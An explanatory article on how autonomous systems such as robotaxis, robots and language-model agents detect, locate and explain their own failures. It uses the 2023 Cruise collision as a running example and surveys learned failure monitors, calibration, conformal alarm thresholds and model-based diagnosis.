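# How Autonomous Systems Explain and Assess Their Own Failures

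## What is failure introspection, and what must it deliver?

Failure introspection is a system's use of information about itself to detect, locate and explain its own failures. The systems concerned are self-driving cars, robots and language-model agents, all of which act with little or no human control. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The word "introspection" comes from psychology, but engineers use it to mean something closer to the self-test that a machine runs on its own parts, extended to machines whose behaviour comes largely from training on data. They make no claim about inner experience when they use the word.

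A machine that notices its own failure can stop or ask for help. If it can also give the cause, its owners know what to repair. Machines often have one ability without the other, as happened in a road accident in San Francisco.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, was running driverless cars in the city. At about 9:29 p.m., one of them, empty, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars pulled away. A pedestrian walked into the far crosswalk against her signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet underneath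 it.

Cruise paid the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical cause and filed a redacted version of the analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The robotaxi's software had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently, and it last labeled her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi braked only because it detected something unidentified in the road ahead.

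Its collision detection system then correctly registered the contact. To locate the contact on the car, the system looked up the object tracks (the software's running estimates of where each nearby object is) from the instant before impact. The lidar, the car's laser ranging sensors, then detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The track therefore put the pedestrian beside the car, and the software classified a frontal collision as a side impact. The prescribed response to a frontal collision was an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact, which the software rated as less severe, was to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it kept driving to find somewhere to pull over.

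The dragging ended because the car's left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. This mismatch put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, which brought it to a stop three seconds later. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes, from the company's own inquiry, that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent's investigators compared the car's internal data with its camera footage and found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. They synchronised the footage with the logged perception, prediction and planning data, set the moment of contact as time zero, and reviewed everything frame by frame. The video showed that the front bumper reached the pedestrian first. Her lower legs were visible in the left side camera from the collision until the car's final stop, but the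 software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Cruise's engineers had already reached the same conclusion about the error. Cruise stated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered the software in 950 vehicles, that the system had wrongly characterised the crash as a "lateral collision" and that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software.

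Cruise paid for the analysis, and Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who had no outside funding for his paper, advises readers to assume that the published material shows the company in the best possible light. This caution matters little for the side-impact error, because the finding embarrasses Cruise and the video confirms it, but it matters more for whether the car could have avoided hitting the woman at all.

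### Fault, error and failure

In dependability engineering, the study of how far people can rely on a technical system, three words that are often interchangeable in ordinary speech have separate meanings. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, such as a broken part, a bug, a wrong database entry or a design gap.

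In the Cruise case, the failure was that the car drove off with a person under it. The error was the stored classification "side impact", together with the misplaced track it was based on. There were at least two faults. One was the rule that took the place of impact from the last available track, even when the sensors could barely detect what the car had hit. The other was the mislabelled lane edge in the map. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed put despite the side-impact classification, and the error would have remained in memory without leading to a failure. Many errors never lead to one, which is one reason a system can run for millions of miles with an unnoticed fault.

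Exponent reported no hardware failures and no software faults that could have contributed to the accident, using "fault" in the narrow sense of something malfunctioning. Koopman prefers the term "functional insufficiency" for cases where a system does what it was designed to do but that is not enough. The distinction matters for introspection because a self-test that looks for broken components will pass a car like this one. The car had requested a recalibration of its right front camera on the morning of the accident, but technicians did the work before noon, and the car was not in a degraded state when it reached the intersection.

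### Four tasks

*Detecting* a failure means deciding that a run has failed, is failing or will fail, without explaining why. The robotaxi detected the collision at once but did not detect that its interpretation of the collision was wrong, despite several signs. An anti-lock braking event occurred 0.23 seconds after contact, as the wheel went over the pedestrian, and a traction-control event followed at 3.8 seconds. The pedestrian's legs were visible in the camera image throughout. Engineers now train monitors, programs that watch a system while it runs and raise an alarm, to detect such signs.

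*Locating* a failure means finding the part or step responsible. The wheel-speed alarm helped, but it pointed to the wrong place. Cruise defined a degraded state as the presence of one or more "latched failures", so the alarm in effect reported a fault in the car's own machinery. The machinery was fine, but the responsible step was in the collision detection system, and people had to find it afterward.

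*Explaining* the cause goes further, because it requires showing how that step produced the outcome and what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. The explanation depends partly on what one expected of the system. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian entirely only if it had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman takes the same figure as proof that the car had time to stop, since the industry advertises fast reactions. He adds that the software had predicted crossing paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian but did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. Both accept the data but disagree about what standard the car should meet,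 which the logs cannot establish.

*Choosing a response* is the purpose of the other tasks, but it doesn't always require a correct diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis made the car pull over. The car later stopped, ending the dragging, because it detected something wrong with its motion. It still had no correct diagnosis, but stopping was right whatever the cause. Koopman argues for extending this caution to any detected collision, after which the car should wait briefly for a remote operator before moving. Operators connected within five seconds in this case, but the pullover was already under way. Waiting would leave more cars stationary in traffic. Cruise had been heavily criticized for stranded robotaxis that summer, and Koopman suspects that this pressure shaped the design. A system can do without much self-knowledge when a cautious default does little harm, but it needs to know more about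 what went wrong when stopping is itself dangerous or disruptive.

### Before, during and after the task

A system can carry out these tasks at different times. In *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich distinguish assessment before a task (whether the system is likely to succeed), during it (whether its actions are bringing it closer to the goal) and after it (whether it succeeded, and why or why not). They say a claim of competence must name the goal, system configuration and environment it applies to, since a robot that does a task well in one room may do badly in another.

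They also propose a way to explain a failure once it has been detected. A system acts on a *model*, meaning its assumptions about how the world and its own body behave, and on a *mechanism*, such as a reward function, which encodes its goal. Either can fail to match reality. In their example, an agent plans with a table of probabilities for what each action will lead to. It records what its actions did lead to and compares this history with the table. If the two differ markedly, the model is wrong, and the agent can report it as too inaccurate for the mission. If they agree but a separate check keeps finding failed tasks, the rewards do not express what the owner wanted.

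This short conceptual paper has no experiments, but its idea applies well to the Cruise case. A car that has had a side impact should roll forward freely when it pulls over. The Cruise car met resistance at the wheels, and comparing this with the expected motion would have cast doubt on the verdict of a side impact rather than on the wheels. However, the comparison needs an explicit prediction, and a large neural network that maps camera images straight to actions may not contain one in readable form.

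### What an account can rest on

A system's account of its own failure can draw on the system's internal states at the time of the failure, the record of what it did, or general knowledge of how such systems fail. Most real accounts combine these sources.

Internal states are the values the system was working with, such as the misplaced track, the side-impact classification, or the activity inside a neural network. They are the best evidence of why a system acted, but they can still be wrong about the world. If the robotaxi had reported that it was pulling over because of a side impact, it would have given the true cause of its behaviour, even though the impact was actually frontal. The states of neural networks are also hard to interpret, and researchers disagree about whether language models have privileged access to their own states, meaning information about themselves that an outside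 observer of their inputs and outputs lacks.

The record consists of video, logs, commands and tool calls, and its usual weakness is incompleteness. Shortly after midnight on the night of the accident, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had stopped completely right after the impact. They did not know this was false. The longest video the company had at that hour ran for 14 seconds and did not include the pullover. Language-model agents leave a fuller-looking record in the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, but how much of that text reflects what drove the answer is disputed.

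General knowledge is the most misleading of these sources because it can suggest a plausible but wrong cause. The car had lost the label "pedestrian" for the woman it dragged, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the dragging. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so a correct position would have changed the car's response but a correct label would not. Someone who knows self-driving cars but has not seen the data might well blame a failure to recognise her as a person, because such failures are common.

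A wrong explanation of a failure can sound right because it describes what usually happens. Someone reasoning from general knowledge would give it whether or not the usual thing happened this time, and a listener with the same knowledge has no way to notice the error. Language models are especially prone to this because they have learned from many bug reports and accident write-ups. They can produce a fluent diagnosis of any system, including themselves, without using any facts about the run in question. The remedy is to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the failure goes away.

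### Faithful and plausible explanations

In explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making the behaviour of AI models understandable to people, an explanation is *faithful* if it names what in fact caused the behaviour, and merely *plausible* if it only sounds right to the person who hears it. The field also separates explanation by design from post-hoc explanation, which a different process produces after the model has made its decision. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) gives decision trees as the standard case of explanation by design. The path through the tree is the computation, so anyone can read off why the model gave its answer. The paper's post-hoc examples are LIME, which perturbs an input and fits a simple substitute model to the resulting changes in output, and SHAP, which divides the credit for an output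 among the input features by a rule from cooperative game theory.

A post-hoc explanation can be faithful, but someone has to test whether it is. Explanation by design largely removes that doubt, but only for the decision step. A decision tree that received "side impact" as an input would have given a readable reason for pulling over, whether or not that input was correct.

### Calibration and AUROC

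Failure detection is much easier to score than failure explanation, because evaluators can usually check afterwards whether a run failed. Two measures recur in the literature.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a robot gives each of 100 runs an 80% chance of success and 80 succeed, it is calibrated on those runs. If only 60 succeed, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

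*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two failed runs get alarm scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a failed run with a successful one, and the failed run has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

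The measures are independent of each other. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time and predicts an 80% chance of success before every run is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives good and bad runs the same score. Conversely, dividing every alarm score by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged but ruins the scores' calibration.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare failures are. Cruise estimated that the same defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A monitor that caught every such case but gave one false alarm per 100,000 miles could have an AUROC close to 1, yet its operators would face 100 to 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

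### How much of this exists

Explanation has no comparable standard, as the review by Beyer and colleagues shows. In April 2025 they searched four digital libraries for work since 2000 on systems that explain, diagnose or reflect on themselves, and kept 105 of the 507 papers they found. Only 56 of the 105 defined explainability, even implicitly. The reviewers used their own definition of self-explainability, which is the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. Twenty-four papers met it, some of them on a generous reading.

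Most of the 24 are proposals with at best a proof of concept. One group trained a neural network to spot anomalies in a model car's behaviour and sort them by a list of known causes, and another tested generated explanations in a driving simulator. The reviewers rank such systems from 0, no explanation, to 5, a system that can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to anyone concerned. No working system got beyond level 2, at which a system recognises by itself that some behaviour needs explaining and supplies the explanation. One proposed design would reach level 4, at which explanations adapt to the user's needs and questions.

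They found no accepted way to evaluate the results either. Researchers choose measures to suit their own case, such as readability, accuracy, effectiveness for users and faithfulness. None of the self-explaining systems had been tested to see whether its explanations stay stable under small changes.

The review probably undercounts existing work. Its search terms did not include "introspection" or "failure prediction", so it will have missed much of the robotics work on monitors, and its cut-off date excludes most recent research on language-model agents. Its definition of self-explanation also omits the most important requirement, that the stated reason be connected to the system's decision. A system qualifies if it outputs a reason while it runs. One of the 24 papers, for example, has a language model judge whether a web address is a phishing attempt and justify the verdict in under forty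 words.

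## How can a system notice that it is failing?

Engineers have built far more systems that raise an alarm than systems that explain one, and most learned alarms are built the same way. Engineers run the system, record what its sensors received, and mark where the output was wrong or the run ended badly. They then train a second model, the monitor, to predict those marks from something available at the time, such as the camera image or the activity inside the first model. The monitor's task is easier because it doesn't have to solve the original problem. For example, it is easier to tell that a photograph is too dark for judging distances than to judge the distances.

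### Learning from recorded failures

The name "introspective perception" comes from *Introspective Perception* by Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), who put such a monitor on a small drone flying through a forest. They credit Morris, who worked on robots that map underground spaces, with bringing introspection into robotics in 2007. Other researchers had trained predictors of vision failures before the 2016 paper.

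The drone steered by a single forward camera. Its software estimated depth from successive frames, and a planner then chose among 78 possible paths, each five metres long. To find out when the depth estimates were bad, the team mounted a stereo camera, which measures depth from two viewpoints at once, beside the first one. They ran the single-camera and stereo versions of the software during the same flights and treated the stereo depth map as the truth. They graded each image by the fraction of paths that the single-camera software had correctly sorted into safe and unsafe, so nobody had to label images by hand. The team collected 60,000 images in summer and winter and trained on 50,000 of them.

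The monitor combined a neural network for the still image with another for the motion between frames, and gave each moment a failure score between 0 and 1. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone stopped its normal planning and shifted position for three seconds without turning, because sudden rotation and bad exposure were known to spoil its depth estimates. With the monitor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to step in. The monitor helped more where the trees stood closer together.

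Daftry and colleagues also claimed that raw images predict failure better than the system's own uncertainty does. They ranked test images by predicted reliability, discarded the worst and measured the depth error on the rest. Their image-based monitor identified bad images better than the variance the depth software reported for its estimates did. They repeated the comparison with two other depth estimators, and for the least accurate of these, the system's own confidence did little better than chance. This makes sense because the confidence comes from the same computation that went wrong.

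However, the monitor was trained on 50,000 graded examples and the variance used none, so the result supports learning from past failures at least as much as it supports reading raw images. Daftry and colleagues expected a combination of the two methods to work better than either alone.

Their labels came from special flights made before deployment. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) let the robot keep labelling its errors while it works. A mobile robot has overlapping sensors and views the same objects repeatedly, so its estimates should agree with one another. If it drives two metres towards a wall, the estimated distance should fall by two metres. Where estimates conflict, the robot records an error and later uses it to train the monitor. The monitor predicts how large an error to expect from a given sensor reading, not just whether there will be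 one, so the robot can give doubtful readings less weight. Rabiee and Biswas applied this to stereo depth estimation and to visual mapping, in which a robot works out its own position while building a map, and report far smaller errors in the robot's estimates of its state. The labels can still be wrong, because two sensors with the same error agree with each other and the robot then records their estimates as correct.

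Human takeovers in automated cars are another source of failure labels. When the driving system cannot continue safely, it disengages and a human takes over, and each recorded takeover marks a failure. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a Munich thesis written partly at BMW, trained classifiers to predict these takeovers from the data that preceded them. Sequences of the car's state, such as speed and steering angle, gave 78.8% accuracy, and the car's planned paths gave 79.6%. Camera images did better, at 85.1%, which fits the drone result, and combining all three raised accuracy to 89.1%. Even seven seconds ahead, the combined version caught over 86% of the failures, with false alarms on fewer than 15% of the uneventful sequences.

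A warning seven seconds ahead may give a driver enough time to look up and take the wheel, but it doesn't show which part of the car is in trouble. Kuhn counted every disengagement as a failure, whichever component caused it. He also trained a separate monitor for one component, the network that assigns each pixel of the camera image to a class such as road or pedestrian. The monitor marks the pixels likely to be misclassified, which narrows down where an error is but doesn't identify its cause.

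### What a monitor can read

A monitor can take its evidence from several points in a system. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a review by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, lists raw sensor data, the intermediate outputs of the perception software, its final output, and combinations of these. The review found that most published methods use only one source.

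Monitors that read the raw input can warn before the main system has computed anything, and they work with any system. But an input that looks fine may still set off a fault inside the network, which a monitor that reads only the input cannot detect.

Output uncertainty is the easiest sign of failure to obtain, because most networks already attach a confidence value to their answers. These values are often unrealistic, and small disturbances of the input can distort them further. One remedy is to rescale the values against known results. Another is to run several networks, or one network several times with random parts switched off, and measure how much the answers differ. The second remedy takes several times as much computing power, which a moving car may not have.

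A monitor can also compare the activity inside the network with patterns stored from earlier runs. If the current pattern is far from all of them, the input is probably unlike the training data, or *out of distribution*. Rabiee and Biswas point out that this doesn't cover failures on familiar inputs. A depth estimator may have been trained on thousands of shadowed surfaces and still be unable to estimate the distance to the next one, because the input doesn't contain the necessary information.

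Finally, a monitor can check consistency between parts of the system or over time. If an object detector loses a cyclist whom the tracking software still follows, the detector has probably made a mistake. These checks use equipment the car already has. Yatbaz and colleagues note that they fail when all the methods being compared fail together.

Nearly all the monitors in the review give a yes or a no. Its authors list the identification of the kind of fault as an open problem. (MIND, which detects failures in robot policies and also explains them, is a more recent exception.)

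### Monitors for robot policies

Much recent work concerns robots with no separate perception module to check. Each robot's *policy*, the learned program that turns observations into actions, is a single large network. The most general policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. These networks have no internal depth map to compare with a more accurate one, so researchers usually label whole runs as successes or failures.

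*SAFE* (2025) monitors the features in a VLA's last layer, the long lists of numbers from which the VLA computes its next action. When these features are plotted in two dimensions, those from failing runs gather in one region, even when the tasks are different. In one run, the features stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it. A small network reads the features and outputs a failure score, adding less than a millisecond per step. It trains on both successful and failed runs from several tasks.

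Here too, the policy's internal activity, as read by the trained monitor, was a better guide to failure than the probabilities the policy assigned to its own output. On simulated tasks that the monitor had not trained on, the simpler of its two versions reached an average AUROC of 0.78, against 0.74 for the best alternative. Measures based on output probabilities did much worse. For OpenVLA, a widely used open model, they scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on new tasks, where 0.50 is chance.

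Labels for whole runs can mislead a monitor about individual moments. If a robot grasps a carrot properly but then misses the bowl, labelling every moment of the run as a failure trains the monitor to treat a good grasp as a sign of failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels but requires only that the monitor's highest score in a failed run exceed its highest score in a successful run by some margin. A second rule finds the sharpest jump in the score during a failed run and pushes the average after the jump above the average before it. The monitor thus has to learn where a run goes wrong without labels for individual moments. In simulation with OpenVLA, it reached 83.4% balanced accuracy on new tasks, against 77.5% for *SAFE*'s simpler version. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not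 flagged, so guessing gives 50%.

Park and colleagues also compared their monitor with a general vision-language model that watched the video and judged whether the robot was failing. The model scored 71.2%, against 84.3% for their monitor, and took 2.3 seconds per step instead of a thousandth of a second. That speed difference is decisive for a moving robot. But the comparison is too weak to support their conclusion that the policy's internal features hold more information about failure than the images do, because the vision-language model had no training on these failures, and a single frame judged as failing was enough to class the whole run as a failure.

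Both of these monitors need failed runs, which take time to collect and sometimes damage hardware. Failures also vary widely. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show one policy failing to put a square on a peg in half a dozen ways, including dropping it too early or too late and leaving it tilted. Their system, FAIL-Detect, trains only on successful runs. In its best version, a network learns to convert observations from these runs into random noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. If a new observation converts into a very improbable value, it is unlike anything in the successful runs, and the failure score rises.

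FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are for the best of several scoring methods in each setting, so a user who must choose one method in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. FAIL-Detect took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, a rival method that samples 256 possible plans at every step and checks whether they agree with the previous ones.

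Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, likewise do without failures, but they don't rely on novelty alone. An unfamiliar scene may not stop a robot from doing its job, and a robot can go wrong in a scene that looks perfectly ordinary. They therefore combine two scores. One measures how far the policy's last-layer features f lie from those in its training data, using the squared Mahalanobis distance

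(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where μ is the average of the training features and Σ, their covariance matrix, records how they vary together. A departure counts for more in a direction in which the training features hardly varied.

The other score measures how much the robot keeps changing its plans. A VLA typically plans a chunk of actions, carries out the first few and plans again, so the unused end of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. When a run is going well, the two plans nearly match where they overlap. The monitor averages the mismatch, divides it by how fast the robot is moving, and smooths the result heavily because only repeated changes of plan suggest trouble. The monitor raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold.

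Seligmann and colleagues tested the two scores on real robots, measuring them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when every failure scores above every success. With a policy called X-VLA, plan consistency did better on a precise block-handling task (0.92 against 0.83), and feature distance did better on a long task with a drawer (0.90 against 0.83). Combining them gave 0.86 on the block task and 0.91 on the drawer task. With another policy, on a task with cups, the combination reached only 0.63, though this was still the best result of all the methods tried.

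### Where to set the alarm

A monitor outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the robot stops. Daftry and colleagues used 0.5. All four robot-policy monitors use *conformal prediction*, which sets the threshold from successful runs and gives a bound on false alarms.

The basic version needs nothing more than counting. Take n successful runs that the monitor did not train on and write down the highest score that each one reached. Let a be the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. Compute

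k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up, and use the k-th smallest score as the threshold. An alarm sounds when a run goes above it.

If a new successful run is exchangeable with the n old ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. It can cause a false alarm only if its rank is above k, and there are n + 1 − k such ranks. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is no more than a because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − a).

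With 99 successful runs and a = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, and the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new successful run sets off the alarm only if it ranks 96th to 100th out of 100, which happens at most 5% of the time. A 5% bound requires at least 19 successful runs, because with 18, k would be 19 and there is no 19th score.

The bound needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the monitor is. Its derivation doesn't use failed runs, so it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch them. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy the bound and catch only about 5% of failures. The 5% in the bound is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected, and the rate for the set they did collect may be 3% or 8%.

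*SAFE*, FAIL-Detect and the monitor of Park and colleagues vary the alarm threshold during a run, because a score that is normal while the robot is grasping may indicate failure once it should have finished. Seligmann and colleagues keep the threshold constant because their runs differ too much in length. Their monitor sounds an alarm when either of two scores is too high, so false alarms from both can add up.

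### When failures are rare

When a defect is as rare as the one in Cruise's cars, false alarms far outnumber real ones. This can also happen at much higher failure rates, even when the threshold performs as guaranteed. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and its monitor catches 90% of the failures but gives a false alarm on 10% of the successes. The monitor catches 45 failures and raises 95 false alarms (10% of the 950 successes), so about one in three of its 140 alarms is real.

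If the false-alarm rate fell to 5% and the system still caught as many failures, almost half of its alarms would signal real failures. But a higher threshold usually catches fewer failures, and catches them later, because the score takes longer to reach it.

Laboratory tests tend to hide the problem because robots fail often in them. The policies that Park and colleagues monitored in simulation succeeded in 40% to 84% of their runs. *SAFE* used 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task for its tests on a real robot. If half of the 1,000 runs had failed, the same monitor would have raised 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so nine in ten alarms would have been correct, even though its balanced accuracy would still have been 90%.

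Park and colleagues averaged their results over permitted false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Those rates are reasonable for comparing methods but far too high for a robot that usually succeeds. The same problem applies to Kuhn's disengagement predictor, which used ten-second driving sequences. An hour contains 360 of these, so a 15% false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic would give the driver 54 false warnings every hour.

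How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. The forest drone lost only three seconds each time it shifted position, so it could do so often. A driver who has to take the wheel, or an operator who has to inspect a stopped robot, will tolerate far fewer alarms and may start to ignore them.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor that learned from the same data as the system it watches may have the same gaps. If that data included no glass doors, the policy may drive the robot into one while the monitor's score stays low. The risk is greater for monitors that read the policy's own features, because if the policy's network doesn't detect the door, its features cannot represent it.

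Researchers usually test for this by keeping some tasks out of the monitor's training. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent from experiments by Park and colleagues, who ran all three methods. The first number in each cell is for tasks the monitor had trained on, and the second is for new tasks. The "feature distance" column uses a Mahalanobis distance that, unlike the one in VLA-FAIL, also used examples of failure.

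| Setting | Feature distance | *SAFE*, simpler version | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 67.0 / 51.3 | 82.3 / 77.5 | 85.2 / 83.4 |
| π0.5, simulation | 63.7 / 61.1 | 78.8 / 64.1 | 85.6 / 71.3 |
| π0.5, real robot with cubes | 68.3 / 68.1 | 99.2 / 79.7 | 96.6 / 91.4 |
| π0.5, real robot in a toy kitchen | 77.9 / 63.0 | 78.4 / 87.8 | 96.8 / 97.2 |

Feature distance fell to chance level on new tasks in the first setting. The trained monitors mostly lost accuracy too, in one case nearly 20 points, but they stayed well above chance, so what they learn about failure carries over to some extent. The numbers for individual methods are less trustworthy than the general pattern, because Park and colleagues were comparing their own monitor with rival ones, and theirs did best on new tasks in every setting.

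These tests don't fully answer the objection, however, because a shared blind spot would appear only in a situation new to both the monitor and the policy. In *SAFE*'s main simulations, the policies had already been fine-tuned on the benchmark that supplied the tasks, so the held-out tasks were new only to the monitor. The real-robot trials come closer, because nobody had fine-tuned the policy for any of the 13 tasks, and *SAFE*'s monitor still did best. But those trials used the same robot in the same laboratory.

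Xu and colleagues changed the conditions the policy worked in. In simulation, they moved a camera up by 10 centimetres in the middle of a run, and thresholds set on normal runs continued to work. In one test on real robots, they crumpled the towel that the robot had to fold and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In another, they gave a green towel to a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey ones. The policies now succeeded only occasionally. With thresholds set on normal runs, most of the scoring methods got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure.

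The monitors raised too many alarms, not too few as the objection predicts, because they had learned what success looks like under normal conditions and treated everything else as suspect. Xu and colleagues remark that the successful runs in altered conditions were often slow and jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Even if they did, the false-alarm bound holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. Resetting the threshold on successful runs from the altered scene might help, but engineers would have to know about the change beforehand and collect successes under conditions in which the robot rarely succeeds.

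A monitor can still miss a failure when the situation resembles normal operation. Xu and colleagues found that their scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a monitor could miss a danger that only the images show. Monitors trained on failures may also miss a new type of failure that resembles none of the recorded ones.

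Evidence that played no part in the original mistake offers better protection. The forest drone's monitor had its own networks, partly trained on unrelated photographs and videos, and it flagged open ground, which it had not encountered before. The wheel-speed mismatch that finally stopped the Cruise car came from sensors that were not involved in the misplaced pedestrian track. But separate sensors can share a weakness. Two cameras facing the same low sun will both fail to detect the road, so comparing their outputs will not reveal the failure.

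## How can a system work out which part of it failed?

When two sensors disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Electronics engineers faced the same problem long before driverless cars existed, when a circuit gave a wrong output and any of a dozen parts might have been responsible. One solution is *model-based diagnosis*, in which engineers describe how every part behaves when it works, and a program looks for parts that cannot all be working, given what the circuit did. Unlike most of the monitors described so far, this method identifies the parts that may have failed.

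### Conflicts and hitting sets

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) expresses the method in logic. A diagnosis starts from a list of components, a system description (SD) and a set of observations (OBS). The system description consists of sentences about normal behaviour, such as "if x is an AND gate and x is not abnormal, then its output is 1 exactly when both its inputs are 1". The formula AB(c) means that component c is abnormal. The description need not specify how an abnormal component behaves.

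The program first assumes that every component is normal. If that contradicts the observations, at least one component must be faulty, and the program looks for a set Δ of components to blame. Δ is a diagnosis if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c not in Δ}

is consistent and no smaller set contained in Δ would do. Without the second condition, the program could always resolve the contradiction by declaring everything faulty. "Smallest" means only that nothing can be left out, so a set of one component and a set of two can both be diagnoses of the same failure.

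Testing every possible set of components would take far too long, since 30 components form more than a billion sets. Reiter therefore works with *conflict sets*, which are groups of components that cannot all be normal given the observations. A *hitting set* contains at least one member of every conflict set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets, those from which no component can be removed without missing a conflict set. Every conflict set has a faulty member, so a diagnosis must include at least one component from each. Once it does, the remaining components contain no complete conflict set and can all be normal together.

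### A car with three sensors

Suppose a car uses a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own detection software, to check for an obstacle in its lane 30 metres ahead. In the system description, a working sensor reports an obstacle if and only if there is one. The lidar and the radar report an obstacle, but the camera reports a clear road.

The camera and the lidar cannot both be right, so {camera, lidar} is a conflict set. So is {camera, radar}. The camera belongs to both, so {camera} is a hitting set on its own. Blaming only the lidar or only the radar would leave the other's conflict with the camera unexplained, but {lidar, radar} covers both conflicts. {camera, lidar} also covers both, but it isn't minimal because the camera alone is enough. The minimal diagnoses are therefore {camera} and {lidar, radar}. Either the camera missed a real obstacle, or the lidar and the radar both reported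 one that wasn't there.

The logic alone can't show which diagnosis is more likely, but failure rates can. If each sensor is wrong in one situation in 100, independently of the others, the chance that only the camera is wrong is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.0098. The chance that only the lidar and the radar are wrong is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0001. The camera is therefore 99 times as likely to be at fault as the other two together. This ratio depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If a common cause, such as a shared clock that has drifted, also makes the lidar and the radar wrong together in one situation in 500, the odds fall to about five to one.

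New measurements can also help. Suppose the car has a second camera. If that camera reports an obstacle, as the lidar and radar do, it forms a new conflict set with the first camera, and the diagnoses become {camera} and {lidar, radar, second camera}. If the first camera is right, the other three sensors must all be wrong at the same time. If the second camera reports a clear road, the diagnoses are {camera, second camera} and {lidar, radar}. Each requires two errors, and low sun could easily have blinded both cameras.

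A test of the camera alone would be more decisive. Engineers could paint a mark on the bonnet that a working camera must detect. If the software failed to find it, the camera would form a conflict set by itself, so every diagnosis would have to include it, and {camera} would be the only minimal one. If the software did find the mark, both original diagnoses would remain possible, because the description covers only how working cameras behave, and a faulty camera may still pass one test.

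### Following a chain of parts

Conflicts can also arise when no two devices measure the same thing. Reiter's main example is a full adder, a circuit of five gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but the faulty adder outputs 1 and 0. The sum digit depends on two exclusive-or gates, X1 and X2, which gives the conflict set {X1, X2}. The carry digit depends on X1, an AND gate A2 and an OR gate O1, which gives {X1, A2, O1}. The minimal hitting sets are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. A fault in X1 alone would explain both wrong digits, because its output feeds both calculations.

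A driving system built in separate stages has a similar structure, since detection feeds tracking, which feeds planning. In the Cruise collision, the collision detection system reported a side impact, which didn't match the wheel speeds. That mismatch would have produced a conflict set containing the collision detection system, the wheels and the wheel sensors.

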